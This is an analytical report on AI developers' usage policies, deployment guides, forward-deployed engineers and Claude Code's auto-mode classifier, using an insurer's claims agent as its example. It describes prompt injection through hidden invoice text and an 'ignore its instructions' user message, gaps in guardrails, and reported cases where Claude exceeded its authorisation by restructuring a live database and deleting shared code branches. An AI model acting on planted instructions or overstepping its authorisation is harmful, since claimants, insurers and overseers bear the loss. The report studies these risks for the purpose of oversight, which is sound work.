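The reviewer no longer has to be a professional in the field but must have training or experience in it and any licence the law requires for the work. An experienced claims handler would qualify. The reviewer must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before the insurer acts on it and remains responsible for the result.

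Anthropic does not specify how long a review must take, or what share of errors it must catch, to count as meaningful. An insurer could therefore claim to comply even if its handler cleared 60 refusals an hour, spending one minute on each. In the earlier example, reviewing refusals was worth its cost only if the reviewer caught at least 10% of the errors. The policy can require the insurer to hire a reviewer, but the benefit to claimants depends on the reviewer's catch rate, which only the insurer can measure.

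The 2026 version also introduced rules for equipment that acts on a model's output without a person approving each action. They apply where the equipment could hurt someone, such as by moving through a shared space, applying force, controlling hazardous materials or acting on the human body. If the insurer sends a drone, steered by Claude, to photograph hail damage in a car park, a qualified person must be able to watch the drone and stop it at any time. If the drone loses its connection to Anthropic's services, it must stop or hold a safe state. The drone itself, or a controller independent of the model, must limit its speed and where it can fly.

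This last requirement is stronger than human review in one respect. A tired reviewer can approve a bad refusal, but a speed limit in the drone's own controller works even when no one is paying attention. It also works if the model follows instructions that someone has planted, since the model cannot change the limit. Decisions about claims have no exact equivalent, because no simple physical limit separates a valid refusal from a wrongful one.

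### When the insurer needs a reviewer

Anthropic excludes a lot of work from these requirements. The main exclusions for recommendations are general information, internal drafting and analysis that is not the final recommendation, and work that explains or carries out a decision a qualified person has already made. These exclusions apply to the insurer roughly as follows.

| What the agent does | Review needed? | Why |
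|---|---|---|
| Pays a claim in full | No | The decision is wholly favourable to the claimant |
| Pays part of a claim | Yes | A reduced amount is not wholly favourable |
| Approves a claim on condition that the claimant uses a certain garage | Yes | Nor is an approval with conditions |
| Refuses a claim | Yes | It determines the outcome |
| Sets the price of a renewal | Yes | Pricing a policy is on the insurance list |
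| Summarises the file for a handler who decides | No | This is internal analysis |
| Sends a refusal that a handler has decided on | No | It carries out a person's decision |

The exemption for favourable decisions covers making insurance payments, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting access to a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. It does not cover loan approvals, job offers or tenancies. Anthropic may have left out loans because a loan can harm the borrower if the repayments turn out to be too high, but this does not explain why it left out job offers. The exemption removes only the need for review, so even when the insurer pays a claim in full, it must still tell the claimant that AI was involved.

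Even "in full" can be hard to apply. Most car policies have a deductible, the amount the policyholder pays before the insurance covers the rest. If the repair costs $4,000 and the deductible is $500, the agent pays $3,500, which is all the policy owes but less than the claimant's loss. It is more sensible to count this as full payment, because otherwise the exemption would cover few car claims, but the text is ambiguous. A decision wholly favourable to the claimant can also be costly to someone else, because paying one driver may involve finding the other at fault, which could raise the other driver's premiums.

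A more serious gap comes from the exclusion for applying a set rule or formula when the model "exercises no judgment about the individual". Suppose the model misreads the date on a claim and the insurer refuses it as late. The insurer could argue that the model only read a date and a fixed rule determined the outcome, so nobody had to review the refusal.

Refusals of this kind could be wrong surprisingly often. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 claims are late. At the earlier error rate of one date in two hundred, the model misreads about 50, and half of these errors make a punctual claim look late. The insurer then refuses about 125 claims for lateness, and 25 of them (20%) are valid. If a reviewer catches 60% of the errors and each wrongful refusal costs a claimant $5,000, reviewing a refusal costs $10 and prevents 0.2 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $600 of expected harm. It would be better to limit the exclusion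 to cases where the facts fed into the rule are not in doubt, though Anthropic could reply that reading bad handwriting is itself a judgment.

The exclusion for internal analysis raises a similar problem. A summary that ends "the damage does not match the claimant's account" contains no recommendation, but a handler with forty files to finish will probably refuse the claim. If the insurer counts the summary as analysis, nobody has to check the handler's decision or tell the claimant that AI was used. The insurer could avoid both safeguards by deleting the word "refuse" from the agent's instructions.

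The policy also leaves out a control the insurer needs to protect itself. If a criminal's planted instruction makes the agent pay a fake invoice in full, the decision counts as favourable and needs no reviewer. Requiring approval for new payees would prevent this, but the high-risk rules don't require it. The omission is defensible because Anthropic wrote those rules to protect individuals, but an insurer that treated them as a complete list of controls would be exposed to this kind of fraud.

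Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges that the contract's limits and safeguards are adequate. This clause was already in the June 2024 version of the policy. A state-run insurer might use the clause to negotiate its own rules on review, but the private insurer could not. Both would still have to follow any local law that requires human oversight, because the policy does not override local law.

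### OpenAI's and Google's rules

OpenAI and Google have similar but much shorter rules. In October 2025 OpenAI merged the separate rules for its products into a single set of usage policies. These policies prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including insurance, without human review. They also prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. OpenAI had already restricted both activities for businesses that built on its models, so the revision mainly changed how widely these limits apply.

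Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, bars automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights in high-risk fields, including insurance, unless a human supervises them. Because the rule covers only harmful decisions, it would probably let the insurer pay a claim in full without supervision, much as Anthropic's does. OpenAI's wording does not distinguish payments from refusals, so a large payment might need review too.

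Of the three sets of rules, Anthropic's require the most from an insurer and define most clearly where its duty ends. The terms "human review" and "human supervision" do not specify who reviews, what training they need, or whether checking a sample is enough. A vague rule is easier to satisfy on paper, but a cautious insurer may review more than it needs to because it cannot tell what is enough. Travelers uses an OpenAI agent to record claims, not to decide them, so that work would probably fall outside all three rules.

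### Whether the rules only loosen

If developers relaxed their policies whenever safeguards got in the way of sales, each version should be weaker than the last, and some of Anthropic's changes do make things easier for customers. The 2025 version replaced a broad ban on lobbying and campaign content with narrower rules, after users complained that the ban obstructed policy research, civic education and political writing. The 2026 version went further and removed a rule against using personal data to target voters. Rijo also notes that automatically generated journalism is no longer on the high-risk list, so those rules no longer require publishers to have a reviewer. The exemption for full payments clearly loosens the requirements on insurers, since the June 2024 rule on claims had no such exception.

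Other changes made the policy stricter for customers. The 2024 version made review mandatory for insurance uses. In 2025 Anthropic added a section on attacks against computers and networks, because more capable agents had made large-scale abuse easier. The 2026 version added the limits on physical equipment, restored the broad duty of disclosure and listed public benefits and access to healthcare as separate high-risk areas. It appeared in the same month as the company's S-1, when a developer concerned only with revenue would have had good reason to make its product look easy to adopt.

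The claim that policies only loosen is therefore false for Anthropic, but there is more support for the weaker claim that they loosen where customers complain. Anthropic attributed its 2025 change on political content to user feedback, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) lists customer feedback, along with the models' growing abilities, as a reason for its yearly revisions. But feedback can also help developers find controls that achieve nothing. By the earlier arithmetic, reviewing full payments cost more than it saved, so dropping that requirement passes the test for good advice.

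The company describes most of the 2026 changes as clarifications of existing rules. That description is accurate for the section on fake accounts and news sites, which gathers restrictions that were scattered across the old text. It is less accurate for the high-risk rules, because an insurer that had relied on the 2025 announcement, or had stopped mentioning AI in its letters, would have had to change its practice in the five weeks between publication and the effective date.

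Anthropic has also kept restrictions that cost it business. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the Pentagon named the company a supply chain risk in February 2026 because it would not lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Federal purchasers could face restrictions or extra scrutiny as a result. Because the bans rule out whole uses of the model, the episode is only indirect evidence of how firmly Anthropic would insist that an insurance company have a reviewer.

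### Whether Anthropic could detect a breach

If the insurer dismissed its reviewers and let the agent refuse claims alone, Anthropic would have trouble noticing, because human review takes place in the insurer's offices. A record of the model's inputs and outputs would show a recommendation to refuse but not whether anyone read it.

An agent leaves more evidence than a chatbot of whether a person reviewed its decisions. If the model refuses an insurance claim and sends the letter through one of its tools two seconds later, nobody can have reviewed the refusal first. An automated system could search for this pattern without any Anthropic employee reading a claim. The search would miss cases where the insurer's own software sends the letters, because the model's record would end with its recommendation.

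Even this check depends on stored records. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Filters can still examine each request as it is processed, but nobody can compare requests later. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains why this is inadequate for the most sophisticated misuse, which can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Wrongful refusals present the same problem, because one refusal for lateness looks ordinary, and only a comparison of thousands would reveal that the model keeps misreading the same kind of date.

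In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days when customers used its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned buyers. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's help page listing the affected models, confirms that the rule also applies on cloud platforms. Under the 2024 terms for Google's cloud, Anthropic had seen only the volume of use. An insurer that qualifies for zero retention can still keep it by processing its claims with an older model.

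Many customers disliked the new rule, especially in regulated industries. Banks and law firms face strict limits on who may see certain information, and letting another company store it means changing contracts and notifying clients. Within three months, Anthropic announced a replacement that it designed with more than 100 customers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes the company as saying it is taking steps to address feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards".

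Under the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can store the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse. The headline about dropping the requirement is a little misleading. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Anthropic let customers hold the data but kept the ability to compare requests over time, which seems a good compromise for both safety and sales. Until the system is ready, however, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications, so Anthropic can't compare their requests over time. The usage policy and the real-time filters still apply to them.

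The system is much less useful for enforcing the high-risk rules. The signals Anthropic names are attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and signs of stolen credentials, and a missing claims reviewer would trigger none of them. The flags also go straight to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and nobody at Anthropic is required to look at them. This works well when a thief is using the insurer's account, because the insurer wants to catch the thief. But if the insurer itself had dropped its reviewers, it would learn nothing new from a flag.

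OpenAI has taken a slightly different approach. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system, then being tested with early customers, that looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without revealing the text. Because this signal goes to the developer, it is better suited to enforcing rules that the customer has a motive to break. The system would help claimants only if OpenAI defined a signal for decisions made without review.

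Published violation figures can mislead readers about how well a policy works. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026) reported a violation rate of about 0.002% for the company's election rules, based on a sample of 250,000 conversations from a single week. That is about five conversations if the rate applies to the whole sample. The figure covers Anthropic's consumer app, where the violation is visible in the request itself. It doesn't measure how often business customers skip a required review, since their requests look the same as those of customers that comply. A count of the businesses Anthropic had warned or suspended under the high-risk rules would be more informative, especially alongside the number it had checked.

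Claimants could supply some of the missing evidence, because they know when a refusal is wrong. Anthropic provides an address for reporting harmful or inaccurate outputs, and the insurer must tell claimants that AI was involved. But the insurer does not have to name Claude or Anthropic, so a claimant may not know which developer to contact. Requiring the insurer to name the model in its refusal letters would cost it almost nothing and would give Anthropic information that does not depend on the insurer's records.

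## Deployment guides and engineers sent to the customer

A usage policy can require the insurer to have a qualified person review refused claims, but it doesn't cover how to test the agent, which actions to hold back or when the system is ready to launch. Developers answer those questions in free deployment guides and, for some customers, by sending engineers to build the system.

OpenAI has published several guides for businesses, each for a different kind of reader. *A practical guide to building agents* is for the engineers who build a customer's agent. It is the closest to the insurer's project because it gives "processing a home insurance claim" as an example of suitable work. *A business leader's guide to working with agents* is for executives whose staff will use ready-made agents. *From experiments to deployments*, from November 2025, sets out a path from trial projects to full production.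 *How enterprises are scaling AI from curiosity to compounding impact*, from May 2026, draws on interviews with leaders at six companies in Europe, including the Spanish bank BBVA.

### What the guides cover

| | Engineers' guide | Executives' guide | Production guide (November 2025) | Interview guide (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failure rates | None | None | None for models; one sales assistant reached 98% accuracy | None for models; one customer halved an error rate |
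| Human review | For high-risk actions, and when the agent keeps failing | Staff check every output | Experts check test results | Leaders should know which decisions "must always retain human oversight" |
| Irreversible actions | Rate each tool's risk; a person oversees the riskiest | ChatGPT agent asks first, or refuses | Nothing | Nothing |
| Testing before launch | Set a baseline, start small | Compare results with a baseline | Tests before each of several checkpoints | Define good quality first; delay launches that fall short |
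| Ways to undo actions | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Incident reporting | Nothing | Nothing | Internal logs and escalation paths | Nothing |
| When not to deploy | When ordinary software would do | When the task is predictable | A "Stop" option at each checkpoint | Leaders should say where not to use AI |

OpenAI could reasonably leave out failure rates, because they vary with the task and go out of date when a new model arrives. The insurer would also learn more from tests on its own claims. But OpenAI could still have told readers where to find current figures.

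OpenAI's advice on when not to use an agent is better than its incentive would predict. It tells engineers that rule-based software may be enough unless the job involves complex judgment, unwieldy rules or a lot of free text. It tells executives that fixed automation suits repetitive work and is easier to audit. An insurer that followed this advice would have the model read the date on a claim form and have ordinary software, which uses no tokens, apply the rule about late claims.

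None of the guides explains how to undo an action. OpenAI tells engineers to rate each of the agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, partly by whether its effects are reversible, but doesn't tell them how to make those effects reversible. The insurer could simply hold each payment to a new payee for a day before the bank releases it. If its fraud team spots a third of fake invoices within a day, the hold would prevent about $133,000 of the $400,000 expected annual loss in the earlier example. The main drawback is that honest garages would wait a day for their money. OpenAI would lose no revenue by recommending the hold, because the agent would do just as much work, so neglect explains the omission better than a profit motive does.

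The guides contain just as little about incidents. They include no request that customers report serious failures to OpenAI or warn the people affected. Without such reports, OpenAI may miss a pattern that no single customer could see.

### When a person can stop checking

The engineers' guide has the most specific advice on human review. OpenAI recommends that a person oversee sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as making payments or authorising large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". These examples are well chosen because they cover the fake repair invoice, which Anthropic's high-risk rules don't cover.

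The weak point is the word "until", because OpenAI doesn't say how much confidence is enough or how to measure it. In the earlier example, a $10 review caught 60% of wrongful refusals, each of which cost a claimant $5,000, so review is worth its cost as long as more than one refusal in 300 is wrong. At exactly that rate, the reviewer would find an error about once in every 500 refusals and would have a 5% chance of finding none in 1,500. The insurer would therefore need to review about 1,500 refusals without finding an error before it could be reasonably sure that review was no longer worth its cost.

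A busy manager may well feel confident much sooner. Even if 2% of the agent's refusals were wrong, six times the break-even rate, the reviewer would have about a 30% chance of finding no errors in the first 100.

An agent's clean record is almost no help in judging the risk of fraud. The chance that a criminal targets the insurer this year doesn't depend on how well the agent has handled honest invoices. If the insurer dropped payment approvals because the agent had proved reliable, it would be mistaking a low error rate on ordinary work for resistance to attack.

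The advice also conflicts with OpenAI's own usage policies, which prohibit automating high-stakes insurance decisions without human review and set no end date for that rule. An insurer that stopped reviewing refusals once its confidence had grown would be following the guide but breaking the policy, which the guide doesn't mention. The guide's age may partly explain this, since it recommends o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI has long since replaced with newer models. But the later guide for executives still refers readers to it for safety advice.

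OpenAI is right that some reviews should end. A person who has to approve every $4 refund forever will develop approval fatigue and pay less attention to the large refunds too. It would be better to end review only when the measured error rate is low enough, and to keep it for decisions that the usage policies cover.

### Two accounts of prompt injection

OpenAI describes prompt injection differently to executives and to engineers, although both groups may work on the same agent. In its guide for executives, OpenAI lists the guidelines it used to train ChatGPT agent, its ready-made product. The agent should ask for confirmation before many real-world actions, refuse high-risk ones such as financial transfers, and "Resist malicious prompts". OpenAI adds that guardrails "ensure safe use of agents", but it doesn't say how often the agent fails to resist malicious prompts. The guide also doesn't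 refer readers to a system card, where developers usually publish such results.

OpenAI is franker with engineers. It warns them that a single guardrail is "unlikely to provide sufficient protection" and advises them to combine several with strict access controls and ordinary software security. The executives' guide is clearly weaker on this risk. That matters because executives, who read that guardrails ensure safety, decide whether to pay for the second and third layers of protection.

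The engineers' guide also has a gap, because OpenAI lists reading PDFs and searching the web as normal uses of an agent's tools without warning that a document can carry instructions. The guide recommends a safety classifier, a small model that screens inputs for attacks. In OpenAI's example, the classifier stops a message in which the user tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. But the user doesn't type the white text on the repair invoice. The agent reads it when it opens the invoice with a document-reading tool. If the insurer screens only what claimants type, the classifier never checks that text.

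A default setting in OpenAI's software kit for building agents adds to the problem. The kit uses "optimistic execution by default", which means that the agent starts work while the guardrails are still checking the request. If they find a violation, the software halts the agent. This makes replies faster and does little harm in a chatbot, since the software can discard a bad answer. But if the check takes two seconds and the agent sends a payment after one, the money has already gone. The guide's remedy is to make the agent pause for checks before it uses a high-risk tool, but an engineer has to notice that the payment tool needs this exception.

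OpenAI is stricter with its own product on unwanted payments, however. It trained ChatGPT agent to refuse financial transfers, but it lets customers build agents that make payments, with a person overseeing them at first. The difference is defensible because ChatGPT agent does many kinds of work for many kinds of people, while the insurer's agent has one job and can be restricted to paying repair invoices below a fixed amount. But this reasoning only holds if the insurer sets that restriction.

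### Speed, testing and "lightweight guardrails"

OpenAI's production guide is a natural place to look for evidence that developers play down safety controls. It tells businesses that "Speed defines success" and that teams with long validation phases "ship what's already obsolete", and it advises businesses to remove friction intentionally. It attributes most slowdowns to access and approvals, and recommends "lightweight guardrails" for companies starting out.

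The last phrase is more reasonable in context, where it applies to a company's first small project, such as a simple internal automation, and comes with advice to set limits on data and name a clear owner. OpenAI also suggests starting with data of low sensitivity. Light guardrails are fine for a tool that summarises meeting notes but would be reckless for an agent that refuses claims. The guide would be safer if it included an explicit warning that such an agent is a bad first project.

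OpenAI's advice is much more careful in the later pages. It recommends that customers expand a project in stages, from a first version to a pilot and then a phased launch. Tests before each checkpoint should cover unusual cases as well as everyday ones. The worked example includes a safety review, and at each step the team can continue, refine the system or stop. This is a real control, and a customer that used it properly would launch more slowly.

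However, the checkpoints mostly measure usage and performance, to confirm that the system is "useful, performant, and cost-effective". A claims agent could meet all three criteria while refusing valid claims, particularly since wrongful refusals save the insurer money. OpenAI's questions for choosing projects include whether the risks are manageable, but not who would bear them.

OpenAI's sales staff reviewed every reply that an AI assistant drafted, and within weeks its accuracy rose from 60% to 98%. A 2% error rate may be harmless in sales emails, but for the insurer's refusals it made each review worth six times its cost. The same accuracy could therefore justify ending review in one business and keeping it in another.

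OpenAI's guides have mixed urgency with caution for some time. The lessons in an older guide, *AI in the Enterprise*, include "Start now and invest early" and "Set bold automation goals", but the first is to test models systematically. OpenAI also says in the conclusion that successful companies aren't rushing AI into every workflow. The May 2026 guide leans furthest towards caution. One of its lessons is "Quality before scale", and the example is Scout24, a property-search company that delayed features when they fell short of its quality standards. OpenAI reports that this led to "fewer reversals", not slower progress. The guide's checklist for leaders includes whether they are willing to slow a launch.

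These passages are strong evidence against the claim that OpenAI's guides simply push customers to deploy fast. They are less useful as instructions, because they say that some decisions must always keep human oversight but leave leaders to work out which ones.

The guides' success stories deserve some scepticism as well. OpenAI chose the customers, and none of the stories describes a deployment that harmed anyone. BBVA appears in three guides. In the oldest, its credit risk team uses ChatGPT to determine creditworthiness "faster and more accurately", with no mention of who checks the result. The bank is also a founding partner of the OpenAI Deployment Company, so it has a stake in the business of sending engineers to customers.

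### The companies that send engineers

The role of forward deployed engineer comes from Palantir, an American data-analysis company that had more of them than ordinary software engineers until 2016. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) describes the job as a mix of software, sales and platform engineering. The sales part distinguishes it from ordinary technical support.

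OpenAI launched the Deployment Company in May 2026 with more than $4 billion of initial investment. It secured about 150 engineers and deployment specialists at the start by agreeing to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm. The private equity firm TPG leads a group of 19 outside partners, and the investors include the consultancies McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini. A typical project begins with a study of where AI could create the most value. The engineers and the customer then pick a few workflows, and the engineers design, build, test and launch the systems.

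Anthropic announced its equivalent a week earlier. Its *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes a firm that Anthropic founded with the investors Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs to serve mid-sized companies such as community banks and regional health systems. Anthropic's engineers work alongside the firm's. Hellman & Friedman (2026) and its partners introduced the firm in July as Ode with Anthropic, built around a services company called Fractional AI. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Frontier Labs’ FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* that Ode has about 160 engineers and $1.5 billion in commitments. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* that Ode prefers Claude but can use rival models where Claude doesn't fit. Google is also hiring forward deployed engineers, according to Liang (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic,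 and Google turn to deployment engineers as AI focus shifts*.

These firms emphasize speed in their publicity. Blackstone (2026) wrote that the new firm would "rapidly bring Claude into" customers' core operations. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said that the Deployment Company's structure would let OpenAI work "at speed and scale", according to ITPro's *OpenAI ramps up enterprise AI push with new consultancy launch*. Launch publicity usually emphasizes speed, so it is weak evidence of what an engineer advises on a particular project.

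### How customers pay, and what that rewards

Most of Ode's clients pay a fixed fee for the design and launch of a custom tool. Fewer than 10% pay a performance bonus, and Ode wants to raise that share. These details come from Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), which AI agents wrote and a second model checked, so they warrant some caution. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* confirms the general move toward payment for results.

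Under a fixed fee, Ode receives the same payment whether or not the insurer's agent needs approval for new payees. But each extra week spent building the approval screen reduces Ode's profit. The customer can deal with this by listing the controls in the contract before agreeing to the fee.

A performance bonus depends on what the parties measure. Le Fil IA describes a project at LogicGate, which sells risk-management software, where Ode's agent cut the time to set up a new client from 120 days to 90 or fewer. LogicGate paid a fixed fee of a few million dollars. If it had paid for each day saved, Ode could have earned more by removing any check that took a day, even a useful one.

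OpenAI has tried a purer form of payment by results. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that some major customers can pay only when the AI completes a task, such as handling a support request. Suppose the insurer pays $5 for each of 200,000 claims that the agent finishes without a person, or $1 million a year. If a person has to approve payment on 40,000 of those claims, the developer loses $200,000 of revenue. It may have done nearly all the computing before the person steps in, so it saves almost nothing, and its loss is about twice the $100,000 in the earlier example of billing by use. Counting an approved claim as finished would remove that loss. Returning the $5 after a wrongful refusal would do little for claimants, because the refusal costs them a thousand times as much.

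Ode's investors own some of its first customers, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blackstone on Launch of Enterprise AI Services Firm with Anthropic* (2026). This could improve some of Ode's advice. If Blackstone owned the insurer, a $10 million fraud would cost Blackstone money, so it would want Ode's engineers to recommend requiring approval for payments. It would not have the same reason to want refusals reviewed, because claimants bear the loss when a claim is wrongly refused. A company may also find it hard to turn down an adviser that its owner has invested in.

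### What engineers answer for

OpenAI's advertisement for the job in London lists three measures of success, which are adoption in production, a measurable effect on the customer's work, and feedback from tests that changes OpenAI's own products and models. The third gives the engineer a reason to look for failures, since OpenAI learns very little from a test that the agent passes easily. OpenAI also lists designing evaluations that reveal "failure modes" among the main duties of a related role, for engineers who work with customers on early versions of new models.

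Other advertisements mention safety and sales within a sentence or two of each other. OpenAI's *AI Deployment Engineer* describes a team that "ensures the safe and effective deployment" of AI and acts as a trusted adviser after the sale. The team's mission is to develop a strong backlog of uses for each customer and drive them into production. Anthropic lists its forward deployed engineers under "Sales" and expects them both to drive adoption and to maintain its "high standards for safety and reliability".

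Recruiters write job advertisements to attract applicants, so the advertisements are only mild evidence of how an engineer behaves. The bonus formula would be much better evidence. An engineer who loses part of a bonus when a launch slips will view an extra month of testing differently from one who doesn't.

None of these documents identifies anyone who must approve a system's safety before it goes live. OpenAI's *Manager, Technical Deployment Leads (TDL), Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* makes managers responsible for "technical and business value outcomes end to end", a phrase that could include safety but doesn't mention it. The London engineers work with OpenAI's security team and its governance, risk and compliance team, but the advertisement doesn't give either team the power to stop a launch, though internal rules may well do so.

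In practice the decision probably falls to the customer, since the insurer chooses when to switch on its agent and has to comply with the usage policy. But many customers hire these engineers because they can't do the work themselves. Anthropic says the mid-sized companies it has in mind "lack the in-house resources to build and run frontier deployments". Such a company would have trouble judging whether its agent was safe to launch.

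A second opinion would help, but many of the obvious advisers have ties to a developer. McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini have invested in the OpenAI Deployment Company, and Accenture, Deloitte and PwC belong to Anthropic's partner network. Their advice may still be good, and a consultancy has its own reputation to protect. But an insurer that wants an independent view should ask about these ties, or hire a security firm that earns nothing from the deployment.

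### What an engineer on site can add

The best argument for sending engineers is that a good control often depends on details that no general guide can contain. BBVA's experience is the clearest public example. The bank's team had worked for months on a tool for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer showed them a different design, in which some agents check the work of others. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. The account comes from BBVA's head of risk transformation. Zhao's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”* repeats it from a *Wall Street Journal* report.

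The engineer cut the errors at least in half, with a control that the bank's own staff hadn't thought of. But developers also like to sell this kind of control, because the agents that do the checking use more of their product. A tool that is wrong one time in five still needs a person to check it if the bank uses it to refuse loans. The example shows that an embedded engineer can improve a system, but not that the engineer would recommend a control that reduced OpenAI's revenue.

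An engineer working at the insurer could learn things that the author of a guide never would. If she sat with the claims handlers, she might notice that they clear 60 refusals an hour. She could then add 50 refusals that she knows to be wrong to the queue, count how many the handlers catch, and remove all 50 before any letters go out. If the handlers catch 30, or 60%, the reviews are well worth their cost. If they catch three, or 6%, the rate is below the 10% at which review breaks even, and the insurer needs a better control. This test would take a few days and settle an argument that nobody can settle from public documents.

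Longer stays also help. According to Zhao, OpenAI's engineers work in teams of one to five and stay with a customer for a few months to several years. An engineer who stays for a year, unlike one who leaves at launch, will see the agent's mistakes and may have to fix them, which is a good reason to add controls at the start.

### What public documents cannot show

All of this evidence concerns how developers recruit engineers, charge for them and advertise them. It doesn't include what an engineer says when the insurer's manager asks, two weeks before launch, whether the insurer could drop the payment approvals. The honest answer might be yes, no, or only for payments below $500. Engineers give such advice in meetings and private messages, and neither the developer nor the customer has much reason to publish it. The customers who speak publicly are mostly satisfied, and some, like BBVA, are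 also partners.

Critics infer from embedded engineers' incentives that they play down controls, while defenders rely on a few success stories. The lack of public complaints doesn't support the defenders, since even a customer that recognised bad advice might keep quiet.

Project files would be better evidence. If the first design of the claims agent included payment approvals and the version that launched did not, the files might show who removed the approvals and what reason they gave. With files from many projects, an auditor could also see whether engineers drop controls more often when they are behind schedule.

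An insurer can create this record itself by listing every control anyone proposed, what the engineer recommended, who decided and why. This would take perhaps an hour a week. Engineers may also be more careful about telling a customer to drop a control when they know the customer is recording their advice.

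## Replacing human approval with an automatic check in Claude Code

Anyone can see a product's default settings, whereas the advice an engineer gives in a meeting leaves little public record. In 2026 Anthropic changed a default in Claude Code, its coding agent, and the change is a way to examine whether less friction means less safety. Claude Code edits files and runs commands, which are typed instructions that can, for example, delete a folder or update a database. It used to ask the programmer to approve each of these steps. For most customers, an automatic check now decides instead.

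Suppose the insurer's programmers use Claude Code to maintain the software around the claims agent. Under the old default, a programmer might get a hundred approval requests a day, nearly all to run a test or install a package. If one is a request to delete the table of open claims, she has to spot it among 99 harmless ones.

### The trial in March

Anthropic introduced the automatic check, called auto mode, for Team plan customers on March 24, 2026, and opened it to all Claude Code users on July 10. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, judges whether actions are safe and approves or blocks them for the programmer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presents it as a safer alternative to turning off permission checks altogether, as some programmers had done to avoid approval requests.

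According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users were approving 93% of requests. Anthropic tested the classifier that replaces their approval on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' work, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, or about 40. In a second test, on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorised, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. Anthropic's past incidents of this kind include Claude attempting to restructure a live database and deleting shared branches of code after misreading an instruction.

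With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it left out overreach that nobody noticed. The test therefore couldn't show whether the classifier was better or worse than a person.

Anthropic was candid about this in March, and its advice matched the evidence well. It called the 17% "the honest number" and said that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully. It also warned that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

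### What 1,053 testers noticed

By August, Anthropic had compared the automatic check directly with people. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

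The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89% of the same set. Anthropic also reports how often each caught what the other missed, so readers can calculate how often both or neither stopped a command.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

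The most useful finding for a customer may be how little human approval adds to the classifier. If the insurer kept routine approvals on top of the classifier, the share of dangerous commands stopped would rise only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed.

The study also measured approval fatigue. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, part of the drop could reflect differences between testers who answer 50 requests in a session and those who answer fewer, rather than fatigue.

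But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even at the start testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Giving programmers more breaks would at best bring them back to rejecting 17% of dangerous commands.

### Why people approve dangerous commands

One likely reason is that the requests are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show the programmer what the script contains.

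Users may also approve an agent's actions because they are under pressure to deliver. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so it isn't good evidence that the user trusts the agent.

By August, Claude Code users were approving 97% of requests. Anthropic suggests that many were clicking by reflex, but the approval rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, which is better evidence of reflexive approval. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people still use their judgment when a decision comes up rarely and they can see what is at stake.

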